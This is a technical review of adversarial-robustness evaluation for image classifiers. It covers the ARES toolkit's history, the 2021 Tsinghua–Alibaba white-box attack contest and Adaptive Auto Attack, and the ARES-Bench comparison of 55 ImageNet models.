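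Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into coarse and fine patterns, and gives the strengths of these patterns to a simple classifier. They attacked networks that had no adversarial training. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the label and the detector missed it. The table gives the attack success rates when the detector uses only the picture as input and its classifier is a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

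| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.00% | 11.67% | 4.33% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 11.00% | 4.33% |
| DeepFool | 53.33% | 53.00% | 48.33% |
| C&W | 42.67% | 48.33% | 46.00% |

DeepFool and C&W mostly evade the detector because they search for the smallest change that works, whereas PGD and APGD only keep the change within the budget. On these undefended networks, nearly all of AutoAttack's successes probably came from its first attack, since even ordinary PGD fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 99.27% of the pictures. That would have left almost no pictures for FAB, which also searches for small changes.

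The experiment therefore shows that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect on networks that a far smaller change would also fool. Robust accuracy depends on whether any adversarial example exists within the budget, and on these networks inconspicuous ones clearly do. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the AutoAttack tests with smaller budgets and still found it weaker than the other attacks when a detector was used. But they used existing attacks unmodified, whereas Carlini and colleagues require adaptive attacks, such as one in which an attacker who knows about the detector tries to fool both it and the classifier.

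The detector was also less accurate than the low success rates suggest. The random forest let through only 11% of AutoAttack's 32-pixel ImageNet pictures, but its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 79.82%. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, the random forest also rejected about a third of the unaltered ones. With logistic regression instead, 29.33% of the AutoAttack pictures got past the detector.

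The point about resolution is stronger as a warning against generalizing from CIFAR-10. Detection became easier as image size increased, so an attack's practical danger at 32 pixels may differ from that at normal sizes. Croce and colleagues caution that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. The objection applies equally to the Tsinghua benchmark, whose white-box attacks included BIM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet. The random forest detected every BIM image on CIFAR-10.

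### Undefended baselines and the leaderboard in 2026

Robust accuracy doesn't measure how much clean accuracy a model lost in becoming robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this loss for all 186 adversarially robust models on the RobustBench leaderboards. It compares each model's clean accuracy with that of the best ordinary model for the same dataset and, where possible, with that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

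| Leaderboard | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap to a similar network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 points | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 points | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 points | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 points | 8.52 points |

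The last column is the better estimate of how much robust training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary model may also have a better design or more training data. It is still a rough estimate, since Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources without retraining anything, and about half of the matches use a related network because no figure exists for the exact one. With only the exact matches, the gap on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ is similar, at 7.92 points, but the gap on CIFAR-100 falls from the table's 17.47 points to 13.96.

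Croce and colleagues compared some of their models with an ordinary network, which had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so Bunzel's statement that RobustBench provides no ordinary baselines is slightly too strong. But a single reference network isn't enough to measure how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness across dozens of different designs. The Tsinghua benchmark has the same weakness, since its one undefended CIFAR-10 model is a much narrower network than the PGD-AT and TRADES models.

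Bunzel's study also describes the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard as of July 2026. The top model under ℓ∞ was a very large network improved with MeanSparse, a method that simplifies a network's internal features after training. Its clean accuracy was 93.60%, 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, compared with 66.58% for the leader in 2021 and 59.53% for the best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests. One figure caption in the study gives the highest robust accuracy as 64%, but the text contradicts it.

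The newest model on any of the four leaderboards dated from 2024. Croce and colleagues had designed RobustBench to keep up with new defenses, and its openness to updates was one of its main advantages over a published study. As of mid-2026, the top model on the list was the most robust of those submitted at 8/255, but a better one may exist that nobody has entered.

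## The ARES toolkit, from RealSafe to ARES 2.0

The Tsinghua team released the software behind its 2020 benchmark so that others could run the same tests. The software was first called RealSafe. Its GitHub repository dates from 19 March 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

### Why the team wrote its own software

Attack libraries already existed in 2020. Dong and colleagues considered CleverHans, Foolbox, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and Advbox, and gave these reasons for not using them:

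- Each library had fewer than 10 of the benchmark's 15 attacks, and most of the available attacks were white-box.
- The libraries included a few defenses, but not the trained models that the defenses' inventors had released.
- None of them produced the two robustness curves.

The first reason applies only to particular attacks, since *Foolbox* (2017) already describes more than 15, behind one interface that worked with PyTorch, TensorFlow and several other machine-learning frameworks. The Tsinghua team could probably have added the missing attacks and a curve tool to an existing library. The second reason is stronger, because badly retrained defenses had been one of the faults of DEEPSEC. Using the original models meant making code from many research groups work with the same attacks, which is enough work for a separate project.

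According to the CVPR slides by Dong and colleagues, RealSafe supported 11 attacks, one fewer than the benchmark's 12 distinct methods. This difference may be why Maho and colleagues gave two different attack counts for ARES.

### The five parts of the first version

The platform had separate parts for datasets, attacks, backbone classifiers, defenses and evaluations. A backbone classifier is the network that a defense protects. The JPEG and Bit-Red defenses, for example, both process a picture before passing it to the same ordinary Inception v3 network on ImageNet. Keeping the network and the defense separate let a tester change one without changing the other.

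To test a new model, a researcher had to write a small wrapper for it. *Defining & Using Models*, a page of the first version's documentation, describes two kinds. A `Classifier` returns only the predicted label, which is enough for a decision-based attack. A `ClassifierWithLogits` also returns the network's raw scores, which a score-based attack needs. The wrapper also records the number of classes, the shape of the images and the minimum and maximum allowed pixel values.

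The *ARES* README, which the Tsinghua group published on its GitHub account, thu-ml, after the renaming, includes an example evaluation command that attacks ResNet-56 with MIM on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the program looks for the smallest ℓ∞ change that fools the model and saves that distance to a file. These distances are enough to draw a robustness curve, which plots accuracy against perturbation budget.

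### Dating the renaming and the rewrite

The team renamed RealSafe to ARES around the end of 2020. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / thu-ml/ares issues and pull requests* lists three proposed changes titled "Change repo's name" and one that reversed the first, but it gives only rounded ages, which point to late 2020 or early 2021. Little else seems to have changed with the name. The README still described a toolkit built on TensorFlow that accepted PyTorch models and came with the same 16 pretrained models.

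ARES's dependence on TensorFlow soon caused problems. Users reported errors with PyTorch models and asked whether ARES could run on newer graphics cards. An automated service proposed the same upgrade four times, from TensorFlow 1.15.4 to 2.5, so the team had not adopted the first three proposals. By about the middle of 2022, the repository contained a folder named `pytorch_ares`, apparently a first attempt at a PyTorch version.

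ARES 2.0 is hard to date because the repository has no releases or version tags. The rewrite was finished by 15 October 2023, the date of the last push that Ecosyste.ms recorded, when the repository already had the ARES 2.0 README. It probably replaced the older code earlier that year, because the automated service was still proposing updates to `pytorch_ares` around mid-2023. The installation instructions use a web address ending in "ares2.0", which suggests the team first developed the new version in a separate repository.

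Two other projects in the field have nearly the same name as the Tsinghua toolkit but no connection to it. IBM's ARES, the AI Robustness Evaluation System, automates red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. IBM Research's *ARES documentation* divides this work into a target, goals, a strategy and an evaluation. *Ares* (2022) is a wargame framework for studying the contest between attackers and defenders of machine-learning models.

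### What ARES 2.0 adds

thu-ml's *Welcome to ARES 2.0* describes a library written in PyTorch that tests object detectors as well as image classifiers, trains robust models and spreads its work over several processors. The team also supplies 65 robust models and 19 attacks for classification, according to thu-ml's *Attacking Image Classification Models*.

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. ARES 2.0 can attack a detector by changing the whole picture slightly or by placing a patch on the objects. In thu-ml's *ares.attack.detection package*, the patch starts out gray by default, and the program improves it over many training pictures. Each time, it scales the patch to fit the object's box. It can also rotate the patch by up to 20 degrees, shift it, or vary its contrast and brightness, so the patch has to work under a range of conditions. ARES then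 measures how well the detector still finds objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

The 2020 benchmark's threat models do not cover patches. A patch can completely change a small area of an image, so the limits on the attacker are the patch's size and position rather than an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. This makes patches closer to something a person could print and attach to a real object.

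The robust-training part of the toolkit runs adversarial training on ImageNet, and thu-ml's *Robust Training for Image Classification* uses a ResNet-50 as the example. Spreading the work over several GPUs helps because adversarial training computes extra gradients for every update.

### Remaining black-box attacks and their settings

ARES 2.0 keeps all of the benchmark's query attacks except ZOO. thu-ml's *ares.attack package* documents three score-based methods (NES, SPSA and NATTACK) and two decision-based ones (Boundary and Evolutionary). The team also added AutoAttack and several newer transfer attacks.

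Testers can choose which of AutoAttack's attacks to run. Running only one of them, Square Attack, gives a model's accuracy against an attacker who can only query the model. RobustBench's combined figure doesn't show this accuracy. The README's citation request still describes the 2020 paper as covering every attack in ARES 2.0, but that paper's benchmark didn't include AutoAttack.

Most attacks with a fixed budget default to 4/255, but AutoAttack defaults to 0.3, about 19 times as large. A budget of 0.3 is common for handwritten digits but far too large for photographs. Comparing PGD and AutoAttack at their default settings would therefore mostly measure the difference in budgets.

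The default settings for query attacks are also much weaker than those in the 2020 benchmark. NES and NATTACK stop after 1,000 queries, compared with up to 20,000 in the benchmark. NATTACK draws 100 samples in each round, so it gets only about ten rounds. NES uses probes 20 times larger than before, which should help against defenses that add noise, but a tester who keeps these defaults will probably still overestimate how well a model resists query attacks.

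### Drawing curves with ARES 2.0

The robustness curves were the team's main proposal in 2020, but ARES 2.0 has no documented tool for producing them. The first version's benchmark package contained the command for finding the smallest successful change. thu-ml's *Welcome to ARES's documentation!* lists packages for attacks, detection, defenses, datasets, models and utilities, but none for benchmarking.

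Users can still produce both curves by writing some code. To plot accuracy against perturbation budget, they can repeat an attack at several budgets or use an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, such as DeepFool or C&W. To plot accuracy against attack strength, they can vary the number of steps or queries.

The default BIM step size in ARES 2.0 can distort the budget curve. In the 2020 benchmark, each BIM step was 15% of the budget, so the steps grew with the budget. ARES 2.0 defaults to 20 steps of 1/255 at every budget. These steps can change a color value by at most 20/255, so at a budget of 32/255 the attack leaves part of the budget unused. The curve would then flatten beyond 20/255 even if the model had no robustness there. To avoid this, the tester would have to enlarge the steps.

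### One evaluation, step by step

In the tutorial on classification, thu-ml tests an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with PGD:

1. The tester downloads the ImageNet validation images and checks the budget, step size and number of steps in a settings file.
2. The tester starts the attack script with two names, `resnet50_at` for the model and `pgd` for the attack.
3. ARES looks up both names in a registry, which links each name to the right code, and loads the model.
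4. The program prepares the pictures in batches of 20. With the example's settings, it crops each one to 224 by 224 pixels.
5. PGD receives the pictures, their true labels and access to the model, and returns altered pictures.
6. The model classifies the altered pictures, and the tester compares its answers with the true labels.

Many networks rescale color values before using them, which could change how much alteration a budget allows. ARES's model classes do this rescaling inside the model by default, according to thu-ml's *ares.model package*. The attack therefore works on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1, and a budget such as 4/255 keeps its usual meaning.

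If the model labels 350 of 1,000 pictures correctly after the attack, its robust accuracy is at most 35%. The tester should then repeat the run with AutoAttack at the same budget. If AutoAttack leaves 320 correct, the better estimate is 32%.

### Maintenance

In 2020, Dong and colleagues promised to maintain the platform and the benchmark. The recorded activity covers about three and a half years. When Ecosyste.ms checked the repository on 28 March 2025, the last push was still the one from 15 October 2023. The repository then had 501 GitHub stars and 88 forks.

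It also had 14 open items, made up of nine questions or error reports and five proposed code changes. Four of the proposed changes were automatic updates to outdated components. The five newest reports had no replies. In one, a user wrote that the Boundary attack produced no perturbation. A tester who uses this attack should first check that it changes the images, because an attack that does nothing would make any model look robust.

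On 6 March 2026, the GitHub page showed 190 commits, six contributors and no releases. The README was the same as a year earlier and still listed Python 3.10.9 and the supporting packages mmengine 0.8.4, mmcv 2.0.0 and mmdet 3.1.0 as the versions to install. Fixed versions help others repeat an old experiment, but they can make the toolkit harder to install alongside newer software. Because ARES has no numbered releases, a paper that uses it should name the exact commit. "ARES" alone could mean the TensorFlow version or the rewrite, which have different attacks and settings.

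*EasyRobust* (2025), which presents a toolkit for robust vision models, includes ARES in a comparison with CleverHans, Foolbox and ART.

### Comparison with other toolkits

ART covers far more kinds of attack than ARES 2.0. According to IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19*, it covers evasion (using adversarial examples against a finished model), poisoning (tampering with training data), extraction (copying a model) and inference (learning about a model's training data), and it handles images, tables, audio and video. RobustBench's library is much narrower and mainly supplies the benchmark's standard test and a collection of robust models. SecML-Torch is a PyTorch library with a few attacks of its own and connections to other libraries, including Foolbox.

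| Toolkit | Scope | Maintenance, with date of reading |
|---|---|---|
| ARES 2.0 | Attacks on image classifiers and object detectors, robust training, trained models | Last push 15 October 2023; 501 stars, 88 forks (28 March 2025) |
| Foolbox | Evasion attacks for models in several frameworks | SecML-Torch still connects to it (June 2026) |
| ART | Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference, for many types of data | 6,028 stars (June 2026) |
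| RobustBench library | AutoAttack at fixed budgets, trained models | Last push 31 March 2025; 735 stars, 100 forks, 6 open issues (31 August 2025) |
| SecML-Torch | Evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks, worst-case results over several attacks | Public roadmap, with more attacks in progress (June 2026) |

The RobustBench figures come from Ecosyste.ms, and the star count for ART comes from OpenTrain, a site that summarizes code repositories automatically. The table allows only a rough comparison because the dates differ by more than a year and stars measure attention better than quality. ART clearly has the largest following. RobustBench's code was updated about a year and a half after the last recorded change to ARES.

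For a robustness test started in 2026, ARES 2.0 is most useful for its combination of query attacks, attacks on object detectors and ready-made robust models. SecML-Torch may be a better starting point for drawing robustness curves. Two of its built-in attacks, FMN and DDN, search for the smallest change that fools the model, which gives the distances needed for a budget curve. SecML-Torch can also combine several attacks into a worst-case result for each image, which the 2020 curves lacked.

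## The 2021 attack competition run on ARES

In early 2021, Tsinghua's TSAIL group and Alibaba Security used the first version of ARES as the platform for a public contest in which teams wrote white-box attacks against defended image classifiers. It ran on TianChi, Alibaba's site for data competitions. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. The winners presented their work that June at CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021).

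In *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*, Su (2021) named the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign as a third organizer and described the event as the first online white-box contest on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The $100,000 prize pool also covered a companion contest, and first place received $20,000.

More than 1,600 teams submitted just over 2,500 entries, an average of fewer than two per team. The organizers counted about 100 high-quality attacks among the entries, which is probably a better measure of serious participation.

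### Rules

| Stage | Who took part | Defenses | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | All teams | 15 public models: 13 for CIFAR-10, 2 for ImageNet | 1,000 from each dataset |
| II | Top 100 teams | 15 secret models, split the same way | Same as Stage I |
| Final | Top 20 teams, with two attacks each | Same as Stage II | 10,000 from each dataset |

The secret models kept teams from tailoring an attack to particular defenses. All 30 models used adversarial training. The organizers said they chose such models because they were the best defenses available, made no random choices, and had usable gradients. These conditions are nearly the same as RobustBench's, and they exclude many of the defenses in the 2020 benchmark. TRADES was among the public models, and FD, the strongest ImageNet model of 2020 under white-box attack, was among the secret ones. Five of the 15 secret models came from a single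 Tsinghua paper on training settings, so the average was weighted toward one way of training.

The attacks were untargeted, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, again as in RobustBench. An attack *A* scored the average misclassification rate over the set of models *M* and the test images *D*:

$$\mathrm{Score}(A)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{M_i\in M}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_j,y_j)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[M_i(A(x_j))\neq y_j\big]$$

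The score also includes images that a model mislabels without any attack, so it equals 100% minus the average accuracy under attack. A score of 51% means the 15 models averaged 49% accuracy under attack.

Each attack could compute at most 100 gradients and run the model forward at most 200 times per image, and each gradient also counted as one forward run. AutoAttack, with up to 1,900 white-box iterations per image, would have far exceeded these limits. The whole test had to finish within three hours on a V100 graphics card, where plain PGD with 100 steps took less than two hours.

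The limits applied to the average over all images, so a team could stop early on images where its attack succeeded quickly and use the saved gradient computations on others. Most of the leading entries did this.

### The leading entries

| Team | Stage I | Stage II | Final | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | 52.53 | 50.93 | 51.104 | Biased starting directions; gives up on difficult images |
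| UM-SIAT | 52.39 | 50.65 | 50.961 | Rescaled loss; different plans for weak and strong models |
| S3L | 52.13 | 50.56 | 50.955 | Sorts images by first attacking at twice the budget |
| BorderLine | 52.40 | 50.69 | 50.895 | Starts by imitating the model's output for another real image |
| Kanra | 52.18 | 50.65 | 50.888 | Many short restarts, then long runs from the best points |
| BalaBala2020 | 51.89 | 50.55 | 50.887 | Reuses perturbations across images |

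The BorderLine team reported its Stage I score after adding each part of its attack. Plain PGD scored 46.18. Choosing better starting points with Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) raised the score to 51.76. Targeting a different wrong label on each restart raised it to 52.09, and adding momentum, as in the Tsinghua group's MIM, raised it to 52.23. The team's own replacement for ODI added the final 0.17 points.

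ODI chooses starting points for PGD by varying the network's outputs. It draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each label, then takes a few steps in the direction that increases the weighted sum of the logits fastest. It draws new weights for each restart, so the starting points produce different outputs, whereas random pixel noise may hardly change the outputs.

Part of ODI's large gain probably comes from a few models on which plain PGD works badly. The winning team later compared the two methods at 100 iterations per image in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). TRADES had 53.31% accuracy under ODI and 54.02% under PGD. Feature Scatter, another of the public contest models, had 42.91% under ODI and 54.63% under PGD. A difference that large on one model out of 15 adds almost 0.8 points to the contest score.

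S3L noticed that about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% almost impossible, so the remaining 10% would decide the contest. To find those, it ran five steps of BIM at twice the permitted budget (16/255 instead of 8/255), then cut the perturbation back to the permitted size. The team dropped any image that survived the larger attack, since an image that is robust at 16/255 is also robust at 8/255. Surviving five steps of BIM doesn't prove that an image is robust, but S3L estimated that it wrongly dropped only about one image in 10,000.

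UM-SIAT addressed the vanishing gradients of the cross-entropy loss, as the DLR loss in AutoAttack also does. Before computing the loss, it divided all the logits by the gap between the true label's logit and the highest other logit. Logits of 10, 8 and 4 and logits of 1,000, 800 and 400 both become 5, 4 and 2. The attack also began with a short trial on each model. If accuracy dropped sharply once the trial switched to targeted attacks, it treated the model as weak and used the remaining gradients to target the nine most likely wrong labels.

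In *CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, the participant c0ldstudy describes first trying a version of C&W, which scored 41.76, well below BorderLine's figure for plain PGD. It suited the rules poorly because it minimized the ℓ2 size of the change, while the contest limited the ℓ∞ size and allowed few gradients. c0ldstudy's team switched to PGD with ODI and parts of APGD, and finished 38th of 1,681 teams with a score of 47.11.

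The order of the top six means little below first place, which green hand held in all three stages. Second and sixth place were 0.074 points apart, a difference of about 110 of the 150,000 model-image pairs in the final. The leading attacks also used random starting points, and the organizers gave no error bars.

### Adaptive Auto Attack

The winning team, from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, developed its entry into Adaptive Auto Attack (A³). Like AutoAttack, A³ uses the same settings for every model. It keeps the structure of ODI followed by PGD, but learns better starting directions during the test and abandons images that seem too hard to attack.

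Ye Liu and colleagues first ran ODI against 11 defended models and recorded which random weights led to successful attacks. The average weight for each label would have been near zero if all directions were equally useful, but each model had its own bias. For most models, successful starts lowered the true label's logit and raised the wrong label's, as expected. For Feature Scatter and the Interpolation model, they raised both. For the Regularization model, they raised the true label's logit and lowered the wrong label's, so the attack worked best when it first pushed the model toward the correct answer. The team suspected that these three models mask their gradients.

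A³ finds the bias as it goes:

1. In the first round, it uses random weights, as ODI does, and records those that led to a successful attack.
2. It adds up the recorded weights for each label and keeps only the sign of each total.
3. In later rounds, it draws the true label's weight from between −0.5 and 0.1 if that label's sign is negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive.
4. It picks one wrong label at random and gives it a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, according to its sign. The other weights stay random.

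To check that the directions mattered, the team also ran the attack with the learned directions reversed. Interpolation's accuracy under attack was 42.52% with random directions, 40.01% with learned ones and 55.47% with reversed ones. For HYDRA, a more ordinary adversarially trained model, the figures were 57.36%, 57.26% and 57.47%. Learning the direction therefore helps much more on models with misleading gradients, such as Interpolation, than on others.

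A³ discards images based on their margin loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong labels minus the true label's logit. At the start of each round, it sorts the images by this loss and sets aside those with the lowest values, where the attack is furthest from success. The share it sets aside starts at zero and grows by 10 percentage points per round up to 90%, then more slowly to 97%, while the rounds lengthen from 25 iterations to 50. The team had found that images that were eventually misclassified were usually in the top 60% by loss after 100 iterations, and much nearer the top later.

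If A³ stops attacking an image that it could have made the model misclassify with more computation, it overestimates the model's robustness. The paper aims to find the "lower bound of robustness", which is the true robust accuracy.

The table compares A³ with AutoAttack on six models. The last two columns give the number of computations, in millions, for AutoAttack and then for A³. The tests used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 ImageNet images.

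| Model | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, A³ | Forward passes | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, trained with extra data | 65.88% | 65.78% | 51.20 → 4.49 | 12.90 → 2.20 |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 53.01% | 42.00 → 3.63 | 10.40 → 1.78 |
| MMA, the model by Ding and colleagues | 41.51% | 41.27% | 33.30 → 3.17 | 8.60 → 1.66 |
| Feature Scatter | 36.62% | 36.31% | 30.00 → 11.02 | 8.20 → 5.44 |
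| Regularization | 1.35% | 0.89% | 3.10 → 2.24 | 2.30 → 1.09 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 34.66% | 34.64% | 13.78 → 2.47 | 3.49 → 1.22 |

A³ reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models in the main comparison, by 0.1 points on average. It needed about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the gradient computations. The WideResNet-70-16 misclassified ten more of 10,000 images under A³ than under AutoAttack, and the ImageNet ResNet-50 misclassified one more.

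The saving in forward passes somewhat overstates A³'s advantage over AutoAttack. Square Attack uses 5,000 queries on each of the roughly 6,600 images that survive AutoAttack on the WideResNet-70-16, which accounts for about 33 million of AutoAttack's 51 million forward passes. A³ avoids these passes because it has no score-based attack, so a tester who uses it alone loses AutoAttack's check for obfuscated gradients. The saving in gradient computations, nearly sixfold on this model, is the fairer comparison.

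The published A³ also used about 220 gradients per image on this model, more than twice the contest limit, so its advantage over AutoAttack is not a contest result.

For most purposes, A³'s lower computation matters more than the lower robust accuracy it finds. Ranking the 35 CIFAR-10 models by A³ instead of AutoAttack swaps only one pair, whose accuracies were 0.02 points apart under AutoAttack. On TRADES, the Tsinghua benchmark's BIM left accuracy 3.7 points higher than AutoAttack did, while A³ left it only 0.07 points lower than AutoAttack. This suggests that white-box attacks were already close to the true robust accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained models. But A³ and AutoAttack both rely mainly on gradients, so they could miss the same adversarial examples.

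### Worst-case testing instead of curves

The contest used ARES for a different kind of measurement than its developers had argued for in 2020. Contestants wrote their attacks with ARES's `Attacker` class, and the organizers recorded only whether each attack succeeded within one fixed budget. The README example by thu-ml instead records the smallest successful change.

A contest needs a single score to rank its entries, so using one perturbation budget doesn't mean that the Tsinghua group had abandoned robustness curves. The organizers could have averaged the score over several budgets, but each additional budget would have required more computation. The published scores are averages over 15 models at one budget, so they don't show how any one model fared or whether the models would rank differently at 4/255.

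Afterwards, the organizers opened a benchmark website that tested defenses with PGD, MIM and C&W at 100 steps each, along with the contest's top five attacks. Like RobustBench, it accepted new attacks and defenses from other researchers.

In the A³ paper, Ye Liu and colleagues use curves against attack strength to compare attacks instead of defenses. They plot the share of images still unbroken against the number of forward passes and gradients for A³ and AutoAttack. Croce and Hein's objection that one can learn little about a defense from iteration counts doesn't apply here, because the curves compare how efficiently the two attacks use computation on the same model.

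### The companion contest on unrestricted attacks

The second contest dropped the perturbation budget. Teams could change ImageNet pictures visibly, as long as people still recognized the same object. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,007 submissions from about 100 teams. In the final, five people compared each successful picture with its original, voted on whether it still showed the same object and rated its quality. AdvRandom won with 2,210 points. GoodAdv, whose members included Xiao Yang, a co-author of the 2020 Tsinghua benchmark, came second with 2,114. GoodAdv had the lowest attack success rate of the top five teams in both earlier stages, and the organizers attributed its high ranking to the visual quality of its pictures.

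## ARES-Bench: 55 ImageNet models tested in 2023

In February 2023 the Tsinghua group posted a second large comparison of models, ARES-Bench, written with researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Alibaba. A journal version later appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet classifiers, up from eight in 2020. They also measured natural robustness, which is accuracy on images that differ from the training data but haven't been altered by an attacker, such as blurred photographs or sketches. Measuring adversarial and natural robustness on the same models let them test whether improving one reduced the other.

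### The models and the attacks

The 55 models include both CNNs and Transformers, trained in four ways:

| Training | Models | What the network learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24 | The standard ImageNet training set |
| Pretrained | 9 | First ImageNet-21K, with 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, then ImageNet |
| Self-supervised | 3 | First images without labels, then ImageNet |
| Adversarial | 19 | Adversarial examples made during training |

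The team trained 12 of the 19 adversarial models itself, using three steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The other seven came from earlier work and include FD, the strongest ImageNet model of 2020 under white-box attack.

ARES-Bench uses three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD with 100 steps, and AutoAttack) and five black-box attacks, all of them transfer attacks. The team dropped the four score-based and two decision-based attacks used in 2020, so ARES-Bench, like RobustBench, does not measure how many queries an attacker would need. They also dropped the curve of accuracy against attack strength and kept only the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget.

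Liu and colleagues drew that curve by running AutoAttack on 1,000 randomly chosen validation images and searching for the smallest budget at which it fooled the model on each image. Each curve therefore shows the worst case over AutoAttack's four attacks, whereas the 2020 benchmark drew a separate curve for each attack. ARES-Bench thus combines RobustBench's attack with the Tsinghua group's curves.

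### Accuracy on shifted images

ARES-Bench tests natural robustness on ten image datasets, three standard ones and seven "shifted" ones, whose images differ systematically from the training data. The table shows the results for an older CNN, ResNet-50, and a newer one, ConvNeXt-L, each with normal and adversarial training (AT).

| Collection | Content | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, AT | ConvNeXt-L | ConvNeXt-L, AT |
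|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | The standard test photographs | 75.9 | 66.1 | 84.3 | 78.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs of the same kind | 63.3 | 53.0 | 74.2 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-Real | Standard photographs, revised labels | 82.6 | 73.7 | 88.5 | 84.6 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 17.9 | 9.1 | 27.1 | 17.7 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 finds hard | 0.1 | 2.6 | 41.3 | 14.1 |
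| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons and other renditions | 35.4 | 40.3 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| ImageNet-V | 3D objects from deliberately difficult angles | 12.5 | 7.5 | 22.0 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital damage | 23.3 | 15.3 | 55.4 | 40.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Photographs with altered texture and style | 7.4 | 13.2 | 23.9 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 23.0 | 21.8 | 40.1 | 45.1 |
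| Average of all ten | | 34.1 | 30.2 | 51.0 | 44.4 |

All of these are accuracies in percent except the ImageNet-C row. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage at five severities each. For each kind *j*, the tester computes the model's error rate CE over all images and severities, and divides it by the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean over the *M* kinds is the mean corruption error:

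$$\mathrm{mCE}(C)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{CE}(C,j)}{\mathrm{CE}(\text{AlexNet},j)}$$

The table gives 1 − mCE. A score of zero means about as many errors as AlexNet, and ConvNeXt-L's 55.4% means it makes a little under half as many. The team averaged this relative score with nine accuracies, which gives a number that is useful for ranking but has no direct meaning.

Pretraining on more data helped most. It raised the average of ViT-L, a large Transformer, from 35.4% to 57.4%, and that of ConvNeXt-L from 51.0% to 57.4%. One self-supervised method brought ViT-L's average to 53.6%, but another hardly changed ResNet-50's. Among normally trained models, ConvNeXt-L had a higher average than any Transformer, which differs from the conclusions of several earlier studies. Liu and colleagues credited features of modern network design other than self-attention, the step in which a Transformer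 relates the patches of an image to one another.

### The trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness

Fourteen of the architectures have both a normally and an adversarially trained version. Adversarial training lowered the average across the ten collections for 12 of them, including drops of 3.9 points for ResNet-50 and 6.6 for ConvNeXt-L. Liu and colleagues concluded that, for a given architecture, increasing adversarial robustness reduces natural robustness.

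However, their average includes the three standard collections, where the drop is the familiar loss of clean accuracy. About three quarters of ResNet-50's drop comes from those three. On the seven shifted collections, its average falls only from 17.1% to 15.7%. ConvNeXt-L's falls from 37.6% to 30.7%, and more than half of that drop comes from ImageNet-A. The trade-off on shifted images is therefore real for ConvNeXt-L but slight for ResNet-50, which started near zero on ImageNet-A and so had little to lose there.

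ImageNet-R is the clearest exception. Adversarial training raised accuracy on it for 13 of the 14 architectures, including ResNet-50 (from 35.4% to 40.3%). Most models also improved on Stylized-ImageNet. Cartoons and stylized pictures keep an object's outline but change its texture, and adversarially trained models seem to rely more on outlines. ImageNet-Sketch fits this explanation less well, since ConvNeXt-L improved by 5 points while ResNet-50 lost about one. Outlines help little when objects appear from odd angles, as in ObjectNet and ImageNet-V, where both models got worse.

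The only architecture that did worse on ImageNet-R after adversarial training was Wide-ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with wider layers. Its normally trained version had 81.5% clean accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the deeper ResNet-152, probably because it was trained with a better recipe. The team collected most of its normally trained models from elsewhere but trained most of the adversarial ones itself, with extensive data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The comparisons therefore reflect other differences in training as well as the effect of adversarial training.

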